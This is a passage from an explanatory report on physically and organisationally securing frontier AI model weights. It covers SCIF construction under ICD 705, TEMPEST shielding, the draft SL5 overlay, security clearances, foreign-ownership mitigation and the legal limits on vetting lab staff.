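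RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) had presented similar restrictions in March. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a consultant, started from the losses a data center must prevent, then removed every step and feature it could do without. Their design has custom equipment, no networking, few deliveries and minimal staff on site. Its users must accept delays and interruptions.

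An intelligence agency that analyzes documents overnight could probably work this way, but a chatbot company that updates its software every day could not. Emergency services, for which RAND also recommends the centers, would need any delays to be short enough for answers to arrive in time.

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, a lab would need separate facilities for its most sensitive work instead of upgrades to the ones it has. RAND says the technology is already proven but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so the cost and reliability of a complete center are still uncertain.

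### Training across several sites

The outbound limit is hardest to reconcile with training a model at several sites at once. In the usual method, each site calculates a gradient (a set of proposed adjustments to the weights), and the sites combine their gradients after every step. A full gradient for a trillion-parameter model is about 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it once at 1 Mbit/s would take about six months, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

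A connection fast enough for ordinary training between enclaves would be too fast to protect the weights, because a gradient is about as large as the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contrasts limits that protect weights with caps on the links between small groups of chips inside a data center, which are meant to prevent training across the groups. If gradients took 10 hours to pass between groups, that might be slow enough to prevent such training, but a limit that let a thief take the weights in 10 hours would clearly be inadequate.

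The overlay's solution is to carry the data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Sites would exchange gradients once a day, so each would work for a full day without the others' updates. It is unclear how much this would slow training or reduce the model's quality.

The other option is a fast direct link between enclaves, protected by several encryptors. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even this could keep out a state. If the link proved secure, they could relax the rule about physical media. For now, a lab that follows the draft has to fit each training run into one facility or accept the delays of moving drives.

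A lab has to make this choice before it builds, because a single large site needs far more power in one place than several small ones. Many companies are already building, and their AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced states, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

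## Building a data center to SCIF standards

The intelligence agencies' rules for SCIFs address two threats that a cap on network traffic can't stop. A thief could carry a drive out of the building or pick up radio signals from the equipment inside. The rules are public, so a lab can copy most of them. But they suit offices best, and a large AI data center uses thousands of times as much power as an office.

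The basic rule is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires every SCIF that the intelligence agencies accredit to meet the same physical and technical standards. Builders work mainly from a longer document, *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), from ODNI's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC).

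### The version in force

The standards are about to change, which affects anyone designing a building now. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026) reports that in January 2025 ODNI told agencies and contractors to review all their SCIFs by the end of that year and finish any upgrades by the end of 2028. On 4 May 2026 NCSC withdrew the compliance-plan requirement on which companies had based that timetable. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, by the property broker Cushman & Wakefield, explains that version 1.5.1 of the specifications, from July 2021, still applies, but that a revision is coming and existing SCIFs may have to meet it.

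The revision will probably require more shielding against radio signals. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) prematurely described the tougher rules as already in force. They expected shielding to become part of the walls, ceilings and doors, and warned that adding it to an existing SCIF may cost more than rebuilding. A lab about to start construction should decide on shielding first.

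### Before construction

A SCIF project needs a government sponsor and an accrediting official, who decides whether the finished space may hold compartmented information. The official and the project's site security manager first assess the capabilities of likely attackers, the weaknesses of the site and the harm a breach would do. They also identify the neighbors, because eavesdropping is easier through a shared wall. The official can approve a nonstandard construction method if it protects at least as well as the standard one, so the specifications leave some room for a building as unusual as a data center.

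The site security manager then writes a construction security plan, which the official must approve before the owner awards a construction contract. The plan covers who may work on the site, who may see the drawings, and how the builder buys, ships and stores materials. NCSC recommends hiring US companies that employ US citizens. It also allows permanent residents, but the official must ensure extra safeguards for workers who are not citizens. The official can also send construction surveillance technicians to screen people and watch the work. These precautions matter because a device hidden in a wall is very hard to find once the wall is closed. They are cheap for an office with a few dozen builders but cost much more for a large data center, which needs thousands.

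### The shell and its openings

The walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows of a SCIF form a closed perimeter. The standard wall has three layers of wallboard, sound-absorbing filling, and sealant along the top and bottom. It runs from the true floor to the true ceiling so that an intruder can't climb over it above the ceiling tiles. A SCIF that stores classified material outside safes and has no outer layers of security also needs steel mesh or plywood in its walls. For a vault, NCSC specifies at least eight inches of reinforced concrete, or steel plates where concrete is impractical.

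The usual sound rating is Sound Group 3, at which people outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers generally need the stricter Sound Group 4. If the occupants lock all secrets in safes and never discuss them in the room, NCSC sets no requirements for sound or forced entry.

Every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the shell could let an intruder in or information out. An air opening larger than 96 square inches and at least six inches across in both directions needs steel bars or a grille, and a hatch through which staff can check that nobody has cut through. Metal pipes may need grounding or a nonconductive section so that they don't carry electrical signals outside. Electricity should enter at a single point, and pipes and wires that serve the rest of the building should not pass through the SCIF.

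### Alarms, entry and accreditation

Sensors cover the doors and the space inside. The time that guards have to respond depends on how the occupants store their secrets:

| Storage | Maximum response time |
|---|---|
| Closed: everything is in approved safes when the room is empty | 15 minutes |
| Open, with security in depth | 15 minutes |
| Open, without security in depth | 5 minutes |

Security in depth means having at least one outer layer of protection, such as a fenced compound with guarded gates, that increases the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the SCIF.

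A training hall is effectively open storage, because the weights are in the chips' memory day and night, so they can't be locked in a safe. Even the stricter response time of five minutes is too slow. In that time, an intruder who connected a laptop to a 10-gigabit link could copy more than a third of a 1 TB model, and in 15 minutes all of it. Pulling out a drive takes seconds. Motion sensors are also of little use in a hall where technicians work around the clock. The lab should therefore encrypt all stored weights, disable unused network ports, and treat the guards as a backup.

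A SCIF has one main door. An approved combination lock secures it when the SCIF is empty, and an electronic access system controls entry when people are working inside. Emergency exits open only from the inside, and their alarms are always on.

The official first grants interim accreditation while the owner finishes testing, installs computers and furniture, and completes a detailed checklist. Final accreditation follows a last review, and inspectors return periodically. Since March 2022, an accreditation must also state its expiry date, if it has one, according to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*.

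### How TEMPEST protection works

Electric currents inside a computer change billions of times a second, and the changes depend partly on the data it is processing. These changes produce weak radio waves and disturb the power supply and any metal nearby. Someone with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from these signals. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study of such leaks and the measures against them.

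Brown, Ramirez and Bonham list five kinds of countermeasure:

- Shielding surrounds the equipment with a continuous layer of metal. Air passes through "waveguides", narrow metal tubes that block radio waves too long to fit inside them.
- Grounding gives stray currents a safe path.
- Nonconductive breaks stop pipes and ducts from carrying signals through the shield.
- Power filters let the slow alternating current of the electricity supply through and block the much faster signals from the computers.
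- Red/black separation keeps wires that carry secrets ("red") away from wires that leave the area ("black"), so that signals can't jump from one to the other.

Engineers measure a shield's effect in decibels (dB):

attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with it)

Shielding with 100 dB of attenuation reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, so a 1-watt signal would leave the shield at a tenth of a billionth of a watt. A weaker shield of 40 dB reduces power by a factor of 10,000.

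Radio power in open space falls with the square of the distance, so a shield that cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10,000 (40 dB) cuts the range at which an eavesdropper can receive it by a factor of 100. A receiver that would work from 1 kilometer away without the shield would have to be within about 10 meters of it. With a 100 dB shield, the calculated distance is 1 centimeter, so in practice the eavesdropper has to get inside or find a flaw. Flaws are common, and a worn door seal or one badly filtered cable can undo most of the protection.

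The National Security Agency's specification for shielded enclosures, NSA 94-106, calls for 100 dB of attenuation over most of the radio frequencies it covers. Ordinary data centers don't have comparable shielding. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions except for classified work.

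Encryption keys need this protection more than weights do because they are much smaller. A signal that leaked 5 kilobits per second would reveal a 256-bit key in about a twentieth of a second. Leaking the weights at that rate would take years, and thousands of chips working at once would mask much of one another's signals.

A hidden transmitter is a much greater danger to the weights. If a supplier or technician hid one in a server, and it ran at 100 megabits per second, it could send out the weights within a day, however strict the cap on the wired network. A good shield would also block that transmission, which is probably the best reason to shield the racks that hold weights.

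### An office SCIF and a training campus

The developer Crusoe announced in March 2025 that its campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, would have eight buildings with a total of about 4 million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts of power. Crusoe began construction in June 2024 and expected to switch on the last buildings in mid-2026. The table compares these plans with an office SCIF, using an assumed size of 5,000 square feet and an assumed power use. SCIFs range from the size of a shipping container to an entire building, according to the trade magazine Area Development.

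| | Office SCIF | Training campus |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 5,000 square feet | 4 million square feet |
| Power | About 50 kilowatts | 1.2 gigawatts |
| Power per square foot | 10 watts | 300 watts |
| Cooling through the shell | A few air ducts | Large water pipes, or huge openings for air |
| Outside technicians | Occasional visits | Frequent visits by specialists in chips, networks, power and cooling |
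| Build time | 12 to 24 months or longer, with accreditation | About two years, without accreditation |

Nearly all the power a data center uses turns into heat, which has to leave through the shell. If air warms by 12°C as it cools the chips and moves at 3 meters per second, each megawatt needs about 250 square feet of openings for air to enter and another 250 square feet for it to leave. An area of 250 square feet is more than 350 times the size above which NCSC requires bars. Filling such openings with waveguides would be expensive and would slow the air.

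Water carries far more heat than air. One six-inch pipe carrying water in and another carrying it out can remove a megawatt of heat if the water warms by 10°C. The shift to liquid cooling makes shielding much more practical because a lab can keep the air circulating inside the shell and send only water through the wall. But radio waves in water are about a ninth as long as in air, so a pipe narrow enough to block them when empty may let some through when full.

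Electricity is harder to bring in. A power filter has to carry the full current, which for the office is about 60 amperes at 480 volts. One of the eight campus buildings, at 150 megawatts, would draw about 180,000 amperes at that voltage. Bringing the power in at 13,800 volts would cut the current to about 6,300 amperes, but the transformers would then have to be inside the shield, and the people who maintain them would have to work there.

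### Cost and delay

Area Development puts the average cost of a SCIF at between $350 and $1,000 per square foot. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, says that space built to ICD 705 costs several times as much as a traditional office. Multiplying the magazine's range by floor area gives a rough estimate for larger sites:

| Space | Floor area | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Office SCIF, or a suite of rooms for keys and administration | 5,000 square feet | $1.75 million to $5 million |
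| One campus building | 500,000 square feet | $175 million to $500 million |
| Whole campus | 4 million square feet | $1.4 billion to $4 billion |

The estimates for the campus could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. A big hall has less wall per square foot of floor than a small office, which lowers the cost, but its filters and pipe openings are far larger, which raises it. The figures also cover complete rooms, so they overstate the extra cost of protecting a building the lab would construct anyway.

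Waiting for accreditation may cost more than construction. Companies reported that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). If a campus holds $30 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, every month they sit idle wastes about $500 million. At that rate, three to eight months of waiting would cost as much as the estimated cost of building the campus to SCIF standards. A lab should have its design reviewed before construction and get its buildings accredited one at a time, so that the first can start operating while the others are being finished.

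### What to shield

A lab can shield the whole data hall, only the racks that hold decrypted weights, or only the rooms where staff manage keys and administer the system.

| Shielded area | What it defends against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hall | Eavesdropping from outside on any equipment in the hall; hidden transmitters anywhere inside | Listening devices inside the hall; a single flaw exposes everything |
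| Racks with decrypted weights | Eavesdropping on the chips, even from inside the hall; transmitters hidden in those racks | Signals from other equipment; racks with open doors or worn seals |
| Rooms for keys and administration | Eavesdropping on master keys, passwords and screens | Keys in use inside the chips; transmitters hidden in the racks |

None of these stops an authorized person from copying the weights, or an intruder from sending them out over an approved cable.

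A lab that shields individual racks instead of whole halls would have to shield almost every rack of AI chips, because chips have to decrypt the weights to use them and almost every rack holds at least part of the model in readable form during training. If 1 gigawatt of the campus's power goes to racks that use 130 kilowatts each, the lab would need about 7,700 shielded racks. Each would have its own door, power filter and water connections to test, whereas shielding the halls would involve only eight buildings. But technicians can switch off one rack before opening it and leave the rest protected. Optical fiber can connect the racks without carrying radio signals out, as long as it enters and leaves each rack through narrow metal tubes.

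The rooms for keys are the best place to start, because they cost the least to build and protect the secrets that leak fastest. A lab could buy them ready-made. Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon announced about 50 mobile SCIFs for suppliers that lack the time and money for fixed ones. Buyers should test such rooms themselves, since NCSC warns that manufacturers' claims to meet SCIF standards may not be accurate.

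For a lab that expects attacks by a state, the next step is shielded racks. Shielding the hall as well makes most sense if the lab also wants to hide how its models work. AI Frontiers says a state's specialists might study a building's power use and emissions for clues to a model's design, which would involve much less information than the weights. Even a perfect radio shield would not hide the total power a site draws from the grid. To hide that, the lab would have to smooth its demand with batteries or generate its own electricity.

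The choice should depend on the site. A hall in the middle of a large fenced property is harder to eavesdrop on than one that shares a wall with another company. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, argues that following ICD 705 as a checklist is as likely to underprotect some facilities as to overprotect others. The government may still be moving toward the checklist approach. Industry representatives told the advisory committee that a new tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every case "high risk", which would force companies to overspend on refitting buildings.

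### What the SL5 overlay changes

The draft SL5 overlay starts from ICD 705 and divides a lab's buildings into two kinds of area. Red Zones may hold protected models and secrets, while Black Zones have no network path to them. Every machine on the SL5 Network, and every place where staff use the network, must be in a Red Zone. A researcher who wants to log in from a San Francisco office therefore needs a Red Zone there.

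This is still less than putting the whole company in a SCIF. Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that doing so is "very, very far" from what SL5 involves, because most of a lab's work does not require direct access to the weights. But the overlay's rule covers everyone on the isolated network, including people who never touch the weights, so how many people it affects depends on how much research the lab moves onto that network.

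For Red Zones, Thiergart and colleagues specify:

- a complete enclosure rated at Sound Group 3 or 4, with no windows except where safety codes demand them;
- radio shielding and power conditioning, and no wireless devices;
- mantraps at every entrance, which are pairs of interlocking doors that let staff check each person before the second door opens;
- the same alarm response times as for a SCIF.

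Weight enclaves also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, so the full version of the overlay combines all three design options. But labs have to apply only the parts of ICD 705 that fit their threats. A lab concerned only with the theft of weights and keys can do less than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may eventually need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers.

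### Accreditation by the lab itself

The overlay differs most from ICD 705 in having the lab accredit its own buildings. Its chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government's accrediting official, and the lab's own vetting replaces security clearances for people who enter without an escort.

It is unclear whether a lab can get real assurance by accrediting its own data center. Under ICD 705, the site security manager writes the construction security plan and inspects the work, while a government official approves both the plan and the result. If a lab lets its site security manager accredit the building, that employee can approve their own plan. A chief security officer would be less involved in the details but would still work for executives who want the chips running, and each month of delay may cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

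The government has recently given companies a similar power for less sensitive spaces. According to ISOO, since January 2026 defense contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas, rooms where they keep ordinary classified material outside safes, by following the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's procedures. But those contractors already hold facility clearances and work under the agency's oversight, and they can lose their classified work if they approve an inadequate room. A lab that approves an inadequate room for its own weights may face no penalty until someone steals them.

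A lab can make its approval of the data center more credible by hiring an outside firm to test the shielding and former accrediting officials to review the design. It should give them the right to report to the board. It should also keep a record, which customers or a government partner can inspect, of every departure from the standard.

Outside reviewers would still lack some of the information that government officials have. NCSC's process relies on classified assessments of which technical attacks are likely in a given place, and the government's TEMPEST specialists use these to decide how much shielding a building needs. A lab without access to the assessments has to guess how much it needs and may spend heavily on the wrong protection.

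## Clearing the company and its staff

The government shares classified threat assessments only with companies and people it has cleared. Its rules for clearing them are in 32 CFR part 117, the regulation behind the National Industrial Security Program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies these rules to most companies. A lab that goes through the process gets a government judgment about its owners, managers and staff, which it cannot produce itself. But the program protects the government's secrets, so a lab can pass every step without making its own weights harder to steal.

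### Sponsorship and the facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, according to eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The company must need access to classified information for a government purpose, though the need can arise as early as the bidding stage. Protecting a valuable commercial product does not meet this requirement, so a lab first has to find an agency that wants to give it access to classified information.

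DCSA then examines the company, which must:

- exist under US law and be located in the United States or its territories;
- have a record of lawful conduct;
- employ enough cleared people to run its security program;
- be free of foreign influence strong enough to make a clearance contrary to the national interest.

The clearance lets the company's staff see classified information, but the company needs a separate approval of its safeguards to store any on its premises. The company also may not use the clearance in advertising, so a lab can't cite it to customers as proof that its models are secure.

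DCSA does not publish a processing time. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and, as of December 2025, returned 67% of them as incomplete, delaying more than 1,000 a year. A sponsored company has until day 20 to submit its forms, so a lab should settle who owns and controls it before an agency requests the clearance. DCSA can grant an interim clearance while it finishes its work.

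### Which managers need clearances

Every cleared company has a senior management official, a facility security officer and an official in charge of its insider threat program. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires all of them to hold clearances at the level of the facility and, except in exceptional circumstances, to be US citizens. The senior management official remains accountable for the facility and can't delegate that accountability.

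The company also has to list its majority shareholders and anyone else who can influence its management or its classified work. DCSA either requires these people to get clearances or lets the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board affirms that the person will see no classified information and is not in a position to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A board can easily affirm this about a retired founder who still owns shares, but much less easily about a chief executive who sets the security budget and can fire the security officer.

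### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or damage its work on a classified contract. A foreign government's power counts even if it has never been used (eCFR). Ownership is only one source of such power. According to Holland & Knight (2024), a company must also report a major foreign contract that would bring in substantial revenue, and foreign debt may need a remedy too.

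The remedies depend mostly on how much say the foreign interest has in choosing the board.

| Remedy | When DCSA uses it | What changes | Limits on the company's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder cannot elect a director | The board excludes the shareholder from classified matters | None |
| Security control agreement | The shareholder does not control the company but is entitled to a board seat | At least one cleared US citizen joins as an outside director | None |
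| Special security agreement | The shareholder owns or controls the company | Outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives | The most sensitive information needs a special finding |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The shareholder owns or controls the company | Cleared US citizens exercise the owner's voting rights | None |

In an example from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a British national owns 10% of the voting stock but cannot appoint a director, and a board resolution may be enough to address the foreign ownership. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation Commercial Space Era* says that remedies can become necessary once a foreign stake reaches 5%, and that a power such as a veto over board decisions can call for a stricter remedy. ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work* describes the outside director that a security control agreement requires.

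A special security agreement lets the foreign owner keep representation on the board, so the government restricts what the company may see. Before the company can see Top Secret, compartmented and certain other information, the government must find that access serves the national interest. It makes this finding when it decides on the facility clearance. According to ISOO, the company waits longer only if another agency must agree, which is the case for Restricted Data, compartmented information and the government's encryption secrets. A proxy agreement removes the restriction because the owner gives up nearly all control, keeping little more than the financial benefits and a say in decisions such as selling the company.

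### A lab with a foreign investor, a foreign founder and overseas offices

Suppose a frontier lab is a Delaware company in which a foreign government's investment fund holds 12% of the votes and appoints one of nine directors. The chief executive, a founder, holds another 30% and is a permanent resident but not a US citizen. Engineers in London and Zurich can log in to the training cluster. The Pentagon wants the lab to adapt its model using Secret documents, so it sponsors the lab for a facility clearance.

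The fund's board seat rules out a simple board resolution. If the fund were the only problem, a security control agreement would probably solve it, although DCSA might ask for more because the investor is a state. The lab could also persuade the fund to give up its seat.

The founder is a bigger obstacle because he or she is not a US citizen. A non-citizen shareholder counts as a foreign interest, and DCSA could reasonably conclude that the founder, as chief executive with 30% of the votes, controls the company. The founder also cannot serve as the senior management official, because that role requires a clearance and only US citizens are eligible for one. Becoming a citizen would make the founder eligible, but it may take longer than the contract allows.

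The lab's best option is probably a separate subsidiary, with an American chief executive, that does all the classified work. The government may then exclude the parent company from classified information instead of clearing it, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The founder would still have power over the subsidiary through control of the parent, so the subsidiary would need a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. A special security agreement would not require the extra finding for Secret documents.

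Only an entity located in the United States can hold a facility clearance, so the London and Zurich engineers cannot work on the classified model. The subsidiary also needs its own network and administrators. If it shared the parent's login system, an administrator in Zurich might be able to create an account on the classified side.

| Feature of the lab | Position in the classified subsidiary | Position at the parent, which keeps the commercial weights |
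|---|---|---|
| Foreign fund | No access | Its director still attends board meetings |
| Founder | No access, and limited or no say in running it | Whatever access the lab allows |
| Overseas engineers | No connection | They can still log in to the training cluster |

The subsidiary would get its clearance, but the weights it started from would be as exposed as before. The lab can apply similar separations to the parent without DCSA's help. It can put a committee of independent directors in charge of weight security and withhold the committee's reports from the fund's director. It can also remove the founder's personal access to the weights, which a chief executive doesn't need, and route overseas research through systems that cannot export the model.

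### Clearing individual employees

The lab cannot use one classified contract to clear everyone who handles its weights. It may request clearances only for the minimum number of people the contract requires, and the rules expressly forbid building up "a cache of cleared employees". If the contract requires 30 engineers, the lab cannot use it to clear the 300 others who work on the commercial model.

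Each candidate fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire on topics including past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The lab's security officer may review the form only to check that it is complete, and may not share the answers within the company. The lab therefore can't use them to decide who may handle its own secrets.

Investigators then check records and may interview the candidate and people who know them. DCSA decides using the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover 13 areas of concern, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances and criminal conduct.

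In late 2024, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average and a Secret clearance took between four and five. A candidate with no adverse information may get temporary access sooner, normally for no more than a year. The lab can start the process before a new employee's first day if the person has accepted a written offer.

Non-citizens cannot receive a normal clearance. The government may grant a limited access authorization to a non-citizen with rare skills that a contract urgently needs, but only if no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization does not cover Top Secret, intelligence or nuclear information. A lab with many foreign researchers therefore can't use the clearance system to vet them for SL5, which calls for protection equivalent to Top Secret.

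### Reporting, insider threats and inspections

A clearance brings continuing duties. The company has to tell DCSA about adverse information on cleared staff, suspicious contacts and changes in its ownership or key managers. Employees must report on themselves and on others they know hold or are seeking a clearance, and they can lose their own clearance if they don't. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Requirements and Policies Manual*, which sets out these employee duties for its staff, also describes continuous vetting, in which automated systems regularly check cleared people against government and commercial databases.

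The company's insider threat program combines warning signs from different departments. NIST's commentary, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in the SL5 overlay, cites evidence that a pattern of disgruntled behavior or conflicts with coworkers often precedes some insider crimes. A manager may know about the conflict while the security team sees only a large download. Combining the two could reveal that someone is preparing a theft, but it also gives security staff sensitive personnel records, so NIST recommends involving lawyers from the start.

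DCSA inspects cleared companies at intervals it chooses, sometimes without notice, and can examine any area under their control. Each company must also inspect itself at least once a year. Its senior official then certifies in writing that the company has corrected any problems it found. DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that doesn't protect classified information, or suspend its eligibility for new classified contracts.

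A lab can copy the reporting duties, the insider threat program and the yearly certificate at little cost. It could also write a penalty into its contracts, for example by letting major customers or insurers cancel if the lab doesn't fix serious findings by a deadline.

### What an investigation can and cannot find

Government investigators can check a candidate's name against FBI and intelligence files and require a polygraph for some positions. A candidate who lies on the SF-86 commits a federal crime. A private employer has no access to intelligence files, and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job candidates. An employer may ask current employees to take a polygraph if it reasonably suspects them of involvement in theft, industrial espionage or sabotage that has already cost the business money, but by then the weights may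 already have been stolen. If a foreign intelligence service has recruited a graduate student with a clean public record, the lab's background check would very probably find nothing, whereas the FBI might already know the recruiter.

A clearance is weak evidence of what someone will do next year. Someone with no debts, arrests or foreign contacts may pass easily and later become disillusioned, or give in to threats against relatives. Continuous vetting can detect an arrest or a bankruptcy, but not a private decision to copy a file. Cleared people have caused several of the government's worst leaks. The clearance process also doesn't test competence, such as whether an administrator can recognize a malicious command.

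These limits make the number of people with access very important. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of working for a foreign service, independently of the others, and that vetting cuts this to 0.5%:

chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

| People with access | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 92% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% |

The percentages are invented, but for any small risk per person, cutting access from 500 people to 20 helps far more than halving the risk that each person poses. A lab should therefore shorten the access list before it pays for deeper checks, and then require two people for the most dangerous actions.

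### The SL5 Task Force's private version

Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, as the closest a company can feasibly get to government clearances. The company would assign each position a level based on the position's access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and would review that level at least yearly.

| Level | Screening and monitoring | Obligations |
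|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; acknowledgment of two-person rules |
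| SenL-5 | Form, interviews and intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form, or "Private SF-86", follows the government's questionnaire but relies on sources that a company can lawfully consult. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. A change of role or a warning from monitoring also triggers a new check. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort.

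Requiring the form from everyone, including staff with only basic corporate access, seems excessive. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that most employees need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would get a deeper review of their foreign contacts. The most rigorous scrutiny would be for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

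The completed forms would be worth stealing, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to find employees who have debts or family abroad. In 2015, the government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. A lab that collects private SF-86s should store them apart from its ordinary personnel files and delete answers it no longer needs. Collecting the forms from fewer people would reduce the danger further.

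Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, and list this among their main open questions. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal authority.

### Legal limits on private vetting

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside company. The employer must disclose the report in a separate document and get the candidate's written permission. It must also give the candidate a copy before rejecting them because of the report. Federal agencies, but not labs, can delay that step during a national security investigation.

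California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, also requires an employer that uses an outside investigator to explain the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the candidate request the report, under its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Just Security reports that Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A candidate working for a foreign intelligence service could learn what the investigators had found.

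Biometric laws affect door access as well as hiring. Illinois requires a company to get a written release before collecting someone's fingerprint or face scan, and lets people sue over violations. A lab with fingerprint readers at an Illinois data center would need a release from each technician who used them. California's privacy law gives employees rights over biometric and other personal data that a large employer holds. California also voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a lab there usually could not ban a departing weight custodian from joining a rival.

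The ban on citizenship discrimination conflicts most sharply with government practice. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, an employer generally cannot prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum or many permanent residents. The main exception is for jobs where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A lab can reserve jobs on an IL6 service for citizens because its contract requires it. If it voluntarily applied the same rule to engineers who guard its commercial weights, it would probably break the law. Separate rules against national-origin discrimination protect citizens too, so a lab could not turn away an American because she was born in China.

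A lab can reduce the legal risk by looking at candidates' conduct. Just Security cites an arms export rule whose criteria include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. A lab could ask every candidate for a sensitive role about the same things. Even then, a policy that treated every relative in China as a warning sign would mainly affect people of Chinese descent, and a court might ask whether the lab needed it.

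Export controls, by contrast, require a lab to decide case by case which employees may see controlled technology. Releasing it to a foreign employee inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies in other industries manage this with written plans for who may see what. Under such a plan, one researcher may need a government license while another faces no restriction.

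### Proposals to clear or vet lab staff

Little is publicly known about how many employees of frontier labs hold clearances or which of the labs' own buildings have facility clearances. This may be partly because companies are banned from advertising a facility clearance, though they can advertise jobs that require a personal one. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes AI work under way at Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which do nuclear weapons research. Such a partnership shows that a company's model is used at a secure site, but not that the company has vetted the people who hold the original weights.

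Under current rules, non-citizens could not get the full federal clearances that Arnold wants for staff who work on high-risk models. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. Many of them are surely citizens, so the rule would exclude fewer than 70%. But a lab could still lose some of the people who best understand its systems, and they might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

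Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives an economic reason to agree: a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and if it alone spends heavily on security, it falls behind its rivals. The argument also applies to vetting, because a researcher who dislikes intrusive questions can join a lab that doesn't ask them. Requiring all labs to vet their staff would remove the less strict lab's hiring advantage, but it would not settle whom the government should check or what it should do about non-citizens.

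Government vetting without a clearance avoids some of these problems. The June memorandum NSPM-11 already lists help with vetting as support that agencies may offer willing companies. Just Security proposes that the government keep any sensitive intelligence to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress override state disclosure rules for a narrow set of AI jobs. The government could then vet foreign researchers as well as citizens without having to invent a classified contract.

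The weakness of this approach is that the lab would have to act on evidence it can't see. Someone refused a clearance can usually learn at least some of the reasons and appeal, but a researcher who lost access to weights because of a confidential recommendation might be unable to correct a mistaken identity or an outdated report. Congress or the agencies should create an appeal before labs start relying on such advice. They should also begin vetting with the few dozen people at each lab who can move weights or release keys. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing clearance mechanisms are too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, so a lab that waits for a crisis before seeking vetting would probably have to rely on people the government has never checked.

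## Requiring two people for access and accounting for copies

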